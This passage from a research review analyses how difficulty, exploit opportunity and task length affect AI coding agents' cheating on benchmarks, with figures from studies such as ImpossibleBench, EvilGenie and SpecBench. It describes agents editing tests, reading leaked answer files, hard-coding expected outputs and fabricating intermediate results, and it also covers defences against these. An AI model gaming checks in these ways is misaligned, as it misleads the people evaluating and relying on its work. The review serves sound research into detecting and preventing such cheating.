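| Tower of Hanoi: fewest possible moves | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 |
| 15-Puzzle: random moves used to shuffle | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 50 |

Five models (GPT-5-codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus) played each game ten times at each level, for 750 runs in total. Cheating rose with difficulty for most models and games.

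Tower of Hanoi does little to separate length from difficulty. The player moves a stack of disks between pegs, and each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. The same procedure solves the puzzle for any number of disks, so the higher levels are much longer but require no new idea. Shuffling the 15-Puzzle more thoroughly also tends to make it longer and harder.

Wordle is more informative because fewer guesses make the game shorter. With a constant hazard per guess, cutting the number of guesses from six to two should reduce cheating to about a third, but cheating increased, so length measured in guesses can't explain the result. Length measured in tool calls still might, because reading files doesn't use up guesses, and an agent with only two guesses may spend longer exploring the file system before it plays. Even then, difficulty would have caused the extra exploration,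 so tool calls would be a mediator rather than a confounder.

Some of the models' written reasoning also supports this. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the file system for the secret word after noting that "a direct deduction seems unlikely with only one guess remaining". This suggests that the hazard of cheating can rise within a run as the chance of an honest win falls, even if the task was manageable at the start.

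In a separate experiment on the same three games, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested whether raising the stakes affected cheating. It compared a plain instruction to win with promises of reward and punishment, and with a threat to replace the model if it lost. Cheating rates changed little, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under more pressure. This suggests that harder games did not lead to cheating by making the agent more desperate to win, since higher stakes should then have had a similar effect. A low chance of honest success seems to matter more than the consequences of failure, at least when those consequences exist only in the prompt.

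With only ten games per level, the standard error is 16 percentage points for a model that cheats half the time, so the pattern across models and games is more reliable than the curve for any single model or game. Opening a file labelled as the game's solution is much simpler than defeating the tests of a large software project, so the results may not carry over to coding.

### Tasks with no honest solution

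The hardest tasks are those with no honest way to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created the contradictory tasks mentioned earlier by changing the tests of two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench supplied 103 hard programming-contest problems, each solved in a single file, and SWE-bench supplied 349 bugs and feature requests from real software projects with many files. In the "one-off" versions, one test requires a wrong answer, while in the "conflicting" versions, two tests require different answers to the same question. The main prompts told the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so any pass counts as cheating.

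GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The chance of an honest pass was zero in both, so difficulty cannot explain the 26-fold difference. The SWE-bench tasks involve more files and more work, and agents had more tools for them. The tools don't seem to be the reason, because *EvilGenie* reports that GPT-5 cheated on around 0% of the impossible LiveCodeBench problems even with the fuller set of tools.

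The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, which were impossible under every prompt, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest prompt and 1% of the time with the strict one. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%.

Newer models differ just as widely. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) ran 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks with each of five models. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their combined 240 attempts, and pointed out the contradictory test in 238 of them. This suggests that an agent that readily reports the problem may not cheat even when the task is impossible.

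However, a clean record on impossible tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will behave on other kinds of task. *CheatBench* (2026), which tested nine agents on several forms of cheating, found an overall cheating rate of 11.2% for the same Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest of the nine. *CheatBench* also warns that obviously impossible tasks can leave an agent unsure what the user expects. An agent may find it easier to recognise and report a contradiction between a test and its instructions than a task that is too hard.

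Zhong and colleagues also found that agents cheated less on the impossible versions of harder SWE-bench tasks. Their explanation is that an agent may need to understand a complicated codebase before it can find a shortcut. The chance of honest success is zero on every impossible version, but the difficulty of the original task still affects how hard it is to cheat.

The way Zhong and colleagues measure cheating probably contributes to this result. An agent that adapts its code to one false test but can't satisfy the genuine ones counts as honest. Suppose an agent is willing to cheat on 60% of both easy and hard tasks, and can satisfy the genuine tests on 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. Its measured cheating rates would be 54% and 24%. An agent that rewrites the tests can pass without satisfying the genuine ones, so the distortion should be larger for models that special-case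 their answers than for models that mostly edited test files, such as the Claude models in this experiment.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models that had learned to cheat during training. They cheated less on problems from the programming site LeetCode than on the simpler exercises in the HumanEval benchmark, which the paper attributes to exploits being harder to carry out on the harder problems. Difficulty can thus raise the incentive to cheat while lowering the chance that cheating succeeds, and experiments that count only successful exploits measure the combined effect.

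### Failing and being denied credit

*EvilGenie* includes solvable and nearly unpassable problems in the same environment. It uses 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and gives the agent ten minutes. The test script and most of the test cases are in the same folder as the agent's solution. Nine of the problems were ambiguous. Some had test cases that broke the problem's own rules, and others had many valid answers but a grader that accepted only one. In one of the latter, any pair of numbers of a certain form was correct, but the grader accepted only (20250126, 1).

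Three commercial coding agents attempted every problem. On the 145 unambiguous problems, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 cheated once, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 three times and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro once, a combined rate of 1.1% over 435 runs. On the nine ambiguous problems, they cheated four, three and two times respectively, a combined rate of 33% over 27 runs. Both kinds of problem had the same files, tools and time limit, so exposure and opportunity are unlikely to explain a gap of this size. But the 27 runs cover only nine problems, and *EvilGenie* acknowledges that some of the behaviour it counts as cheating is debatable. An agent arguably does no harm if it solves the problem correctly and then hard-codes the one answer the grader accepts.

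On the unambiguous problems, the agents produced no correct solution in 171 of the 435 runs, but they hard-coded answers in only four of those (2.3%). Counting programs that rely on rough shortcuts, such as printing zero for every large input, raises this to 35 runs, 33 of them by Claude Code. Problems that were too hard for the agent therefore led to outright cheating far less often than problems on which even a correct solution failed the tests. The ten-minute limit may have contributed, because an agent needs time to discover that it is stuck. Repeated rejection may also increase cheating. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback on each failure, average cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%. But extra submissions also lengthen the run, which could itself explain the increase.

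*EvilGenie* finds less cheating among models that solve more problems, while Zhong and colleagues find that more capable models generally cheat more. Both results make sense if a better model has less need to cheat on solvable problems, while on impossible ones its extra ability only helps it find exploits. Consistent with this, o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more than the other models on *EvilGenie*'s ambiguous problems, though not on the rest. With so few models, differences in training could produce the same pattern. Across the twelve models ranked in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, average cheating rate correlates only weakly with average win rate in honest games (about 0.3).

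### Making the honest solution easier

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents small machine-learning tasks in which a shortcut raised the visible test score but failed on new data. Each task came in three sizes, and agents cheated in 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data, 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. The researchers suggest that more data made the genuine pattern easier to learn. The trend did not hold for a task whose training and test sets contained records from the same users or devices, which let agents look up answers instead of predicting them. Cheating was most common in this task (82.5% overall), and the researchers suggest that the shortcut remained the easiest way to get a high score.

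Dataset size also changes the exploit. In another of their tasks, the labels are coin flips, so there is no pattern to learn and an agent can beat 50% accuracy only by fitting its answers to the visible test set. The smallest version has 20 test labels, and about 1 in 17 sets of random guesses would get at least 14 right. The largest has 20,000, which makes 70% accuracy by luck practically impossible. Any fall in cheating as the dataset grows must come from the exploit getting harder, because there is no honest solution at any size. Agents also cheated least on this task (16.3%), so the absence of an honest solution again did not produce the most cheating.

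Before building the benchmark, Prasad and colleagues tried to provoke cheating in a more open-ended research task. They gave agents targets they could not reach and told them that a funding demonstration depended on the results. They saw no clear cheating. They think an agent has less reason to cheat when it can always make another small, legitimate improvement. An unreachable target may therefore affect agents differently from a test they cannot pass.

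*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) provides some observational evidence on tasks near the limit of what models can do. It ran eight models three times each on twenty coding tasks, and more models tended to attempt cheating on the tasks with more variable scores. The paper treats high variability as a sign of difficulty. But if a task is scored pass or fail, variability is greatest when the agent passes half the time, and it falls as the task gets harder than that. The result therefore fits both the idea that agents cheat more on harder tasks and the idea that they cheat most when success seems possible but uncertain.

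*Breaking Bad* (2026) alters the model instead of the task. It uses steering, a technique that finds a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies some concept, then adds or subtracts that pattern while the model works. Without steering, the model cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting a pattern associated with a task going badly cut this to 39%. Subtracting one for a task that is hard but progressing left it at 77%, and one for an impossible task at 80%. Both rates are only slightly below the 83% for an unrelated control pattern, nostalgia.

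In ordinary runs, the "going badly" pattern also grew stronger before the model cheated. If other models work the same way, difficulty increases cheating mainly when the agent stops making progress. A very hard, week-long task could then produce little cheating if the agent kept making progress, while a simple task could lead to cheating if a single test kept failing.

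## Experiments that make the exploit easier or harder to reach

A stuck agent has an opportunity to cheat only if an exploit exists, the agent finds it, and using it takes little enough effort compared with honest work. If the agent never opens the folder that holds an answer key, the exploit exists but the agent hasn't found it. If an exploit takes forty steps and the honest solution takes ten, the agent has little reason to use it.

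For a single exploit, the cheating rate is the product of three probabilities:

P(cheat) = P(exploit exists) × P(agent finds it, if it exists) × P(agent uses it, if found)

Suppose that half of all tasks contain a leaked answer, that the agent finds it in 40% of runs on those tasks, and that it then copies the answer in half of those runs. The cheating rate is 10%. Halving any one of the three probabilities lowers it to 5%, so the rate alone doesn't show which one changed. The last probability depends on both how much effort the exploit takes and how willing the agent is to cheat.

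When a task has several exploits, closing one may do little to reduce cheating. If each of three exploits would independently lead to cheating in 20% of runs, the overall rate is 49%. Closing one lowers the rate only to 36%.

### Four defences in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman ran his tasks with and without four defences, testing the defences first separately and then together. The sandbox in the table is the isolated environment where the agent works.

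| Defence | What it changes | Cheating rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% | |
| Hardened evaluation boundaries | The grader runs outside the sandbox, rejects malformed output and write-protects its files | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| Reduced file access | Decoys, cached answers and grading data are no longer in the sandbox | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Step verification | The grader recomputes intermediate results or requires proof that a step took place | 4.4% | 32.3% |
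| Randomized outputs | File names vary, or each step must pass on a random code | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| All four | | 0.8% | 87.7% |

The first two defences mostly remove exploits, while step verification and randomized outputs make it harder to fake a result. Agents completed 83.2% of tasks without the defences and 82.8% with all four, a difference well within chance. The work was the same, so task length and the difficulty of doing the tasks honestly stayed almost fixed, which makes this the cleanest available test of opportunity. The defences may have lengthened the tasks somewhat, because passing on a code or producing a log may take extra tool calls, and Thaman gives no call counts for the defended tasks. But extra calls should have increased cheating, and cheating fell when the defences were added.

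In the general equation, the defences cut the cumulative hazard about eightfold. If the hazard is constant, making every task one-eighth as long would have the same effect. Thaman's hard versions, which raised difficulty and length together, only about doubled the average hazard. However, the two changes have no common scale, and a different set of hard tasks might have had a larger effect.

An experimenter could exaggerate the benefit of such defences by starting from an environment that is unusually easy to exploit. Thaman says that he planted no exploits and that his baseline follows the common practice of leaving test files where the agent can read them. He gives a baseline rate of 6.5%, but the plain average of his 13 models' standard rates is 4.6%, and he doesn't explain the difference. Including some hard versions would raise the average, and the comparison would still be fair if both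 conditions used the same mix.

The separate reductions add up to 131%, so in some runs more than one of the defences would have prevented the cheating on its own. If each defence removed its share of cheating independently of the others, all four together would leave a rate of 1.3%, slightly above the measured 0.8%. The difference could be chance, or agents that found one exploit closed may sometimes have turned to another, which would make each defence look weaker on its own than it is in combination.

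If the runs that cheated had needed to cheat to pass, removing the exploits should have lowered the success rate by up to 5.7 percentage points, but the rate held steady. Either the tasks were easy enough for most of those agents to do honestly, as o3 did on the log-filtering task once the leaked index was gone, or their cheating hadn't got them a pass anyway.

### Fewer temptations or fewer means

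Thaman's result may have occurred because a hardened environment contains fewer things that lead an agent to think of cheating, or because the agent is just as willing to cheat but lacks the means. In the second case, the agent would cheat again as soon as it found a new exploit.

Thaman's logs only partly show whether a lower exploit rate means fewer attempts. He counts attempts to disrupt the grader even though they earn no credit, and he treats writing to the task's own files as attempted tampering, so a lower rate in these categories probably does mean fewer attempts. But an agent that looks for a leaked answer and finds no such folder has nothing to read, and listing folders doesn't count as an exploit. The recorded leakage rate would therefore fall even if agents kept looking.

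Two other experiments each hold one factor fixed. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) kept the exploit constant and changed what they told the agent about it. They added a folder named "admin", containing the reference solution and the tests, to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench, a benchmark of practical command-line work. Monitoring software recorded every access to these files. Each model attempted every task with no warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings.

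| Model | No warning | "Avoid vulnerabilities" | "Avoid information leaks" | "Don't access solutions or tests" | "Don't read admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

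The vaguest warning roughly halved the rate for four of the five models, although the files were just as easy to reach. The last warning names the folder, which should make it easier to find, yet those four models hardly ever opened it. Gemini's rate rose under the vague warnings, but this could be chance, since there were fewer than 90 runs per cell.

Clearer instructions may explain part of the drop. The note that Roth and colleagues placed in the folder explains what the files are for but contains no prohibition. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The agent seems to have been unsure what the intent was, so this is hard to call cheating against evident intent. The explicit ban leaves less room for doubt, but GLM-5.2 still ran the forbidden files in one task on the grounds that it had been told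 only not to read them.

The opposite design holds an agent's willingness to cheat fixed and removes opportunities to do so. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one model search for exploits, a second patch the grader after each success, and a third check that honest solutions still passed. They then told a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to cheat on the patched tasks. Its success rate at cheating fell from 76% to zero on KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, and from 39% to 17% on 77 Terminal Bench tasks.

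An agent can cheat less because exploits have been removed or because a warning has made it less willing to use them. Thaman's defences may have worked in either way or both. To find out, an evaluator would have to record failed searches and blocked attempts as well as successful exploits.

KernelBench was also easier to defend than Terminal Bench. Even when the attacker received descriptions of exploits that other teams had already published, patching cut its success rate from 62% to zero on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench. The KernelBench tasks share one grader, so a single patch protects all of them, and Zhong, Segal and colleagues therefore tested the result on just one task. Each Terminal Bench task has its own tests, and many tasks can be exploited in several unrelated ways. On KernelBench, the patches also blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code, since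 the only check was that a reference solution still passed. A patch like that makes the task harder to solve honestly, so the experiment changes difficulty as well as exploit opportunity.

### Hiding the answer at six levels

Thaman's defences changed existence and cost together. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports an experiment that concentrates on discovery, using Wordle and a file that contains the secret word. The game was the same throughout, so neither its difficulty nor its honest length varied. Only the position of the file changed:

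- Level 0: in the agent's home folder, with the location given in the prompt
- Level 1: in the home folder among decoys, so the agent has to list the files
- Level 2: one folder down
- Level 3: two folders down, with decoys at each level
- Level 4: among many more folders and files
- Level 5: as crowded as level 4, with the file encrypted and the key stored elsewhere

Five models played 30 times at each level. The cheating rate fell as the file became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run at level 0 and in none at any other level, even though level 1 requires only a command that lists the folder's contents.

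Whether these two models used the exploit seems to have depended entirely on whether they discovered it. But the step from level 0 to level 1 changes more than what the agent knows. An agent can easily take a prompt that gives the solution's location as permission to use it, and then the 100% rate partly measures obedience. A level 0 prompt that gave the location and also asked the agent to solve the puzzle unaided would separate the effect of discovery from that of apparent permission.

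Observing no cheating in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%, so the models may still look at the file occasionally. The main benchmark of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* covers eleven games with hidden solutions and normally places the file at level 2. On that benchmark, Kimi K2.5 read the file in 1.8% of its runs and Qwen3.6-plus in 12%.

The step from level 4 to level 5 is the best test of how effort affects cheating, because the number of folders stays the same but the agent has to decrypt the answer. The exploit is also slightly harder to discover at level 5, since the agent has to find the key. The added effort consists only of tool calls, so a long search doesn't hurt the agent's chances in the game.

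The effect of a longer run may also depend on how well the exploit is hidden. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, when the agent had received only a vague warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. A longer run gives the agent more time to find a well-hidden exploit, but adds little if the exploit is in plain view, because the agent can find it early.

### Restricting access to the tests

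ImpossibleBench (Zhong et al.) also varies the opportunity to cheat, using tasks that have no honest solution. In its main experiments, agents could read and edit the tests. Other experiments hid the tests or made them read-only by reversing any edits before scoring.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. This was expected because an agent that can't see a false test can't know which wrong answer it requires. Most of the remaining passes seem to have come from agents writing unusually general solutions that happened to satisfy unexpected tests. The result therefore shows that agents lost the means to cheat, but gives little information about their willingness to do so. Hiding the tests also lowered honest performance on the original, solvable tasks, so it would change both difficulty and opportunity on those tasks.

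Read-only access to the tests restored honest performance and was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, but it prevented only one kind of exploit, editing the tests. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder had mostly cheated this way (over 79% of their cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks), while GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods in more than 14% of cases. An agent with several methods can switch when one is blocked, so the same restriction removes much more opportunity for some models than for others.

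### Cursor's comparison of open and sealed environments

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that developers have already fixed in public software, so the answer may be on the web or in the project's version history. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, measured how much this affects scores by comparing a standard set-up with a strict one that removes the version history and blocks almost all internet access (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*).

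Cursor has a stake in the results. It trains a coding model, Composer 2.5, that competes with most of the models in the comparison, and Jain recommends non-public benchmarks such as the company's CursorBench. But the largest drop he reports on SWE-bench Pro is for Composer.

| Model and benchmark | Standard | Strict | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort), SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
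| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort), SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max effort), SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

The stated drops agree with the scores, apart from rounding, but their meaning is less clear. A language model reviewed the logs of 731 Opus 4.8 runs on SWE-bench Pro and classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved the known fix, which is about 55 of the 87 points. If all of those successes had depended on retrieval, the strict score would have been about 32%, but it was 73%. Opus 4.8 could apparently solve around three-quarters of these tasks without looking up the answer.

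This estimate is rough. The strict set-up also cuts off ordinary documentation, which makes honest work harder, and some fixes may be in the model's training data, which would make the model look more capable than it is. Jain reports no accuracy check for the reviewing model. Even so, the gap between 63% and 14 points is wide enough to suggest that much of the retrieval happened on tasks the agent could have solved without it. The ease of retrieval explains this better than task difficulty does.

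The drop in score is a poor measure of the cheating rate because it captures only the cheating that changed a result. Jain concludes from the small drop for Opus 4.6 that newer models cheat much more. That may well be true, but an older model would show the same small drop if it often looked up fixes it could have written itself. Only a review of both models' logs would show which one cheats more. The drops also depend on the prompt, and Jain notes that the model attempted to cheat more when told to keep working without stopping.

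### Measuring opportunity without the agent under study

In all these experiments, the researchers changed the environment themselves. Most benchmarks, however, are collections of unrelated tasks, and comparing those tasks requires a measure of how exploitable each one is. Counting how often the agent cheated would be circular. Counting the exploits it encountered is also misleading, because task length affects cheating partly through that count. The measure should come from attempts by someone other than the agent being studied.

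*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) provides such labels for 1,860 tasks from five collections. The researchers told several models to pass each task's checks without doing the work, and ran more than 40,000 attempts. A language model sorted the results into exploits, honest solutions and failures. This left 395 candidate tasks, and after further attempts and spot checks the researchers confirmed 331 as exploitable, or 17.8% of all tasks. The share ranged from 12.9% to 24.0% across the five collections. Zhong, Segal and colleagues later revised the total to 323 and reported it as 16% of 1,968 tasks, but that denominator counts 108 tasks twice. Without the duplicates, the share is 17.4%.

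An analyst can then run a different agent on the same tasks with ordinary instructions and compare how often it cheats on exploitable tasks and on apparently safe tasks of similar length and difficulty. Nearly all the cheating should occur on the exploitable tasks, and if it doesn't, some of the apparently safe tasks have exploits that the labels missed.

Searches for exploits probably miss some, so a failed search doesn't prove that a task is safe. In the final round, Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to cheat but solved the task honestly in 1,027 of its 2,462 attempts, and those attempts did not help find exploits. The attacker's information also matters. On one KernelBench task, attackers who could not see the grading code missed an exploit in 49 attempts, while attackers who could see the code found it twice.

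That difference suggests a way to score the three parts of opportunity separately. Attackers who can read the grading code give the best estimate of whether an exploit exists. The share of attackers without that access who find the exploit measures how easy it is to discover. One can measure the relative effort it takes by dividing the number of steps in the shortest known exploit by the number in an honest solution. For the log-filtering task, this is two calls divided by eight, or 0.25. Bercovich and colleagues published 3,632 exploit runs and 2,352 honest ones, so others could calculate this ratio for many of their tasks.

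No such score will fit every agent equally well. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two older benchmarks and found cheating on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks but at most 2% of EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 cheated most of the four on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and least on ImpossibleBench. A model that readily opens a leaked solution may be less inclined to tailor its code to a false test, so an analyst should record both the kind of exploit a task contains and how easy that exploit is to reach. Attackers from the same model family as the agent may also overlook the same exploits, which would make some tasks look safe only because neither has found the exploit yet.

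## Experiments with longer tasks and longer runs

Researchers have lengthened the agent's work by asking for larger programs, joining tasks into chains, and giving the agent more time or more rounds on the same task. All of these experiments provide evidence about b, the exponent on length in the general equation, which is 0 if length has no effect on cheating and 1 if every step carries the same risk. Larger programs and longer chains also change what the agent has to do, so difficulty and opportunity tend to rise along with length. Longer runs on an unchanged task mostly avoid this problem, but the agent may behave differently late in a run because of what it learned earlier.

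### Larger programs

The tasks in SpecBench range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately, but Zhao and colleagues hold back a second set that combines the features. In the database task, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering one at a time, while a held-out query may do all three at once. The specification calls for such combinations, so a complete program should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure cheating by the gap, the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

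The gap grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues attribute this growth to the number of interacting parts, which grows much faster than the number of visible tests. But code size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21).

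A large gap often reflects honest failure. In one database run, the agent wrote a separate handler for each feature, and the program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. In a compiler run, the agent plainly cheated. It stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up instead of compiling anything, and the program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues found deliberate exploits to be rare, so most of the growth in the gap may come from large programs that agents left incomplete, as one would expect if larger programs are harder to write.

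Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler under human supervision for a different purpose. Nobody had optimized it against SpecBench's visible tests, so gaming can't explain its gap of 14.5 points. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones. Some agents produced compilers that didn't work at all, and these had a gap of zero because they failed every test in both sets.

The 90th percentile is also a poor guide to how many runs contain cheating. Suppose honest runs have a gap of 10 points and dishonest runs have a gap of 90. If 8% of runs are dishonest, the 90th percentile is 10 points, and if 12% are, it is 90. A change from 8% to 12% would therefore look enormous, while a change from 15% to 80% would not show at all. The general equation requires the share of runs with at least one cheat, which the gap does not measure.

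Exploit opportunity also rises with length in SpecBench, because the number of visible tests per thousand lines falls from about ten on the short tasks to about one on the long ones. A lookup table for 50 tests takes about as much work whether a real solution would need 5,000 lines or 50,000, so it saves far more work on the larger program. With fewer tests per line, an honest agent also gets less feedback and may not notice that its program is incomplete.

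Some pairs of tasks would separate length from test density. The version-control task has 25 visible tests for 10,000 lines and the JavaScript engine has 130 for 60,000, so their densities are similar (2.5 and 2.2 per thousand lines), but the JavaScript engine is six times as long. The page-layout and cryptography tasks are both rated at 15,000 lines, but the first has 127 visible tests and the second has 24. If thin testing causes the trend, the gap should differ more within the second pair than within the first. Two pairs are too few to establish this, but the same comparison across all 30 tasks could.

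Zhao and colleagues kept the tasks the same but added visible tests that combine features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could write the missing parts when the tests required them. On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the combinations were too hard. The gap seems to reflect incomplete visible tests on some tasks and difficulty on others.

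SpecBench also varies program size much more than run length. The agent had ten minutes for each round of work (twenty for compilers), and a whole search usually took two to four hours. A kernel was 70 times as long as a parser, but the agent did not get 70 times as long to write it. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the risk of cheating grows with each hour of work, and the tight time limits probably left more of the large programs unfinished.

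### Chains of tasks

Thaman measured length by the number of tasks in a chain, from one to seven. In a three-task chain from the log family, the agent finds a suspicious time window, extracts the record IDs inside it, and matches them to data in other files. Each result feeds into the next task, and the grader recomputes the results and rejects forged ones. This design is better suited than SpecBench to measuring the cheating rate because it uses fixed rules to record whether each run contained an exploit.

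Cheating was low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off or fell slightly. The average cheating rate for chains of five was 8.1%. If every task in a chain carried the same hazard, the hazard would be 1.7% per task and cheating would rise smoothly with chain length. The table compares this prediction with one that assumes agents cheat only on tasks whose results they cannot check for themselves.

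| Chain length | Same hazard for every task | Hazard only where the agent cannot check | What Thaman observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 0% | Low |
| 2 | 3.3% | 0% | Low |
| 3 | 4.9% | 0% | Moderate rise |
| 4 | 6.5% | 0% | Moderate rise |
| 5 | 8.1% | 8.1% | Sharp rise, to 8.1% |
| 6 | 9.6% | 15.5% | Level or slightly lower |
| 7 | 11.2% | 15.5% or more | Level or slightly lower |

The second prediction is a simple version of Thaman's own explanation. In the first four tasks of each family, the agent can check its work, for instance by counting records or validating a file's format. The fifth task is the first that the grader scores on hidden data or by measurements the agent can't make. An agent that can't tell whether honest work will pass has more reason to fake the result. On this account, the jump comes from a change in the kind of task, and five easily checked tasks in a row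 would not produce it.

This explains the jump but not the levelling off. Like the fifth task, the sixth task in every family is scored on something the agent cannot see, so it should add about as much risk. It may be that in a minority of runs, the agent is prone to cheat whenever it can't check its work. It would already have cheated on the fifth task in those runs, so the sixth would not add any new runs with cheating. Agents may also fail or run out of time before they reach the sixth task.

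Another of Thaman's experiments could test the explanation. He built chains from much smaller tasks, such as validating dates or counting functions in a program, which do not follow the six-step pattern that makes the fifth task special. Their cheating rate was lower, at 2.3% for length five, but he reports the same qualitative trend with length. If that trend includes a jump at five, something other than hidden scoring must be causing it. If the rate rises without a jump, the chains of small tasks are evidence for exposure, and the chains of larger tasks are evidence for exposure plus an effect of hidden scoring.

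The jump may be noise. Thaman ran five chains per model at each length, so one dishonest chain moves a model's rate by 20 percentage points. Across 13 models there were 65 chains per length, and 8.1% of 65 is about five. (Five of 65 is 7.7% and six is 9.2%, so he must have weighted the chains or counted them differently.) If the hazard were the same for every task, there would still be an 11% chance of no cheating at length two, and about a 25% chance of five or fewer dishonest chains at length seven. The data are therefore consistent with a smooth rise. Thaman points out that the jump appears in all four task families, but that leaves only one or two dishonest chains per family.

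The overall level of cheating in the chains is more informative than the shape of the curve. On single standard tasks, the 13 models cheated at an average rate of 4.6%. If they were as likely to cheat on each task in a chain as on a single task, each model's own rate would imply cheating in an average of 19% of five-task chains, or about 12 out of 65. The measured rate is less than half of that. Failed tasks explain only part of the gap. Agents complete about 83% of single tasks, so even if every failure ended the chain, they would attempt 3.6 tasks on average and the predicted rate would be about 14%.

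Tasks in a chain therefore seem to add less risk of cheating than separate tasks. An agent may settle on an honest or dishonest way of working at the start and keep to it, which would make the whole chain behave more like one task. The comparison is rough because the single-task average includes the sixth task in each family, which a five-task chain leaves out. If much of the single-task cheating happened on that sixth task, the shortfall would be smaller.

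Unlike single tasks, longer chains let a model skip laborious earlier work by fabricating an intermediate result. This was the most common form of cheating in chains. The added opportunity should increase cheating, which makes the low rate more striking. Thaman also found that the rate rose more steeply as chains got longer for models trained heavily by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which rewards successful answers. But those models already cheat more on single tasks, and a higher constant hazard produces a steeper curve by itself, so the steeper rise is not evidence that length affects them differently.

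### More thinking and more attempts

Experimenters have to set the run length themselves to measure its effect on a given task, because failure also makes runs longer. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), the longest runs were disproportionately failures, but this doesn't show what would happen if the limit on the number of actions changed.

Experimenters can limit how much a model reasons before it acts. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested six models at low and high reasoning effort in eight settings, most of them unrelated to coding. In one, the model works as a sales agent on the last day of the quarter and can meet its quota only by recording sales that break the rules. In another, it has to summarize several articles, one of which is missing, and a loose check will accept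 an invented summary.

All six models cheated more at high effort, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if effort made no difference. But the increase was small, and the error bars overlapped for three of the models. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating. In the sales task, the Claude models cheated less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. The two Claude models cheated most, or tied for most, with no reasoning, so cheating didn't rise steadily with reasoning.

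For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, high effort meant a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens instead of 2,480, or 6.5 times as many. If each token carried the same risk of cheating, a model that cheated in 10% of runs at low effort would cheat in 49% at high effort. The results show no such rise. A model doesn't have to use its whole budget, but a more basic reason is that reasoning gives it no new files to open and no more chances to submit. Reasoning tokens are therefore a poor measure of exposure, though longer reasoning may help a model notice an exploit or give it time to reconsider one. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that their settings include no long coding tasks, where extra effort might also lead to more actions.

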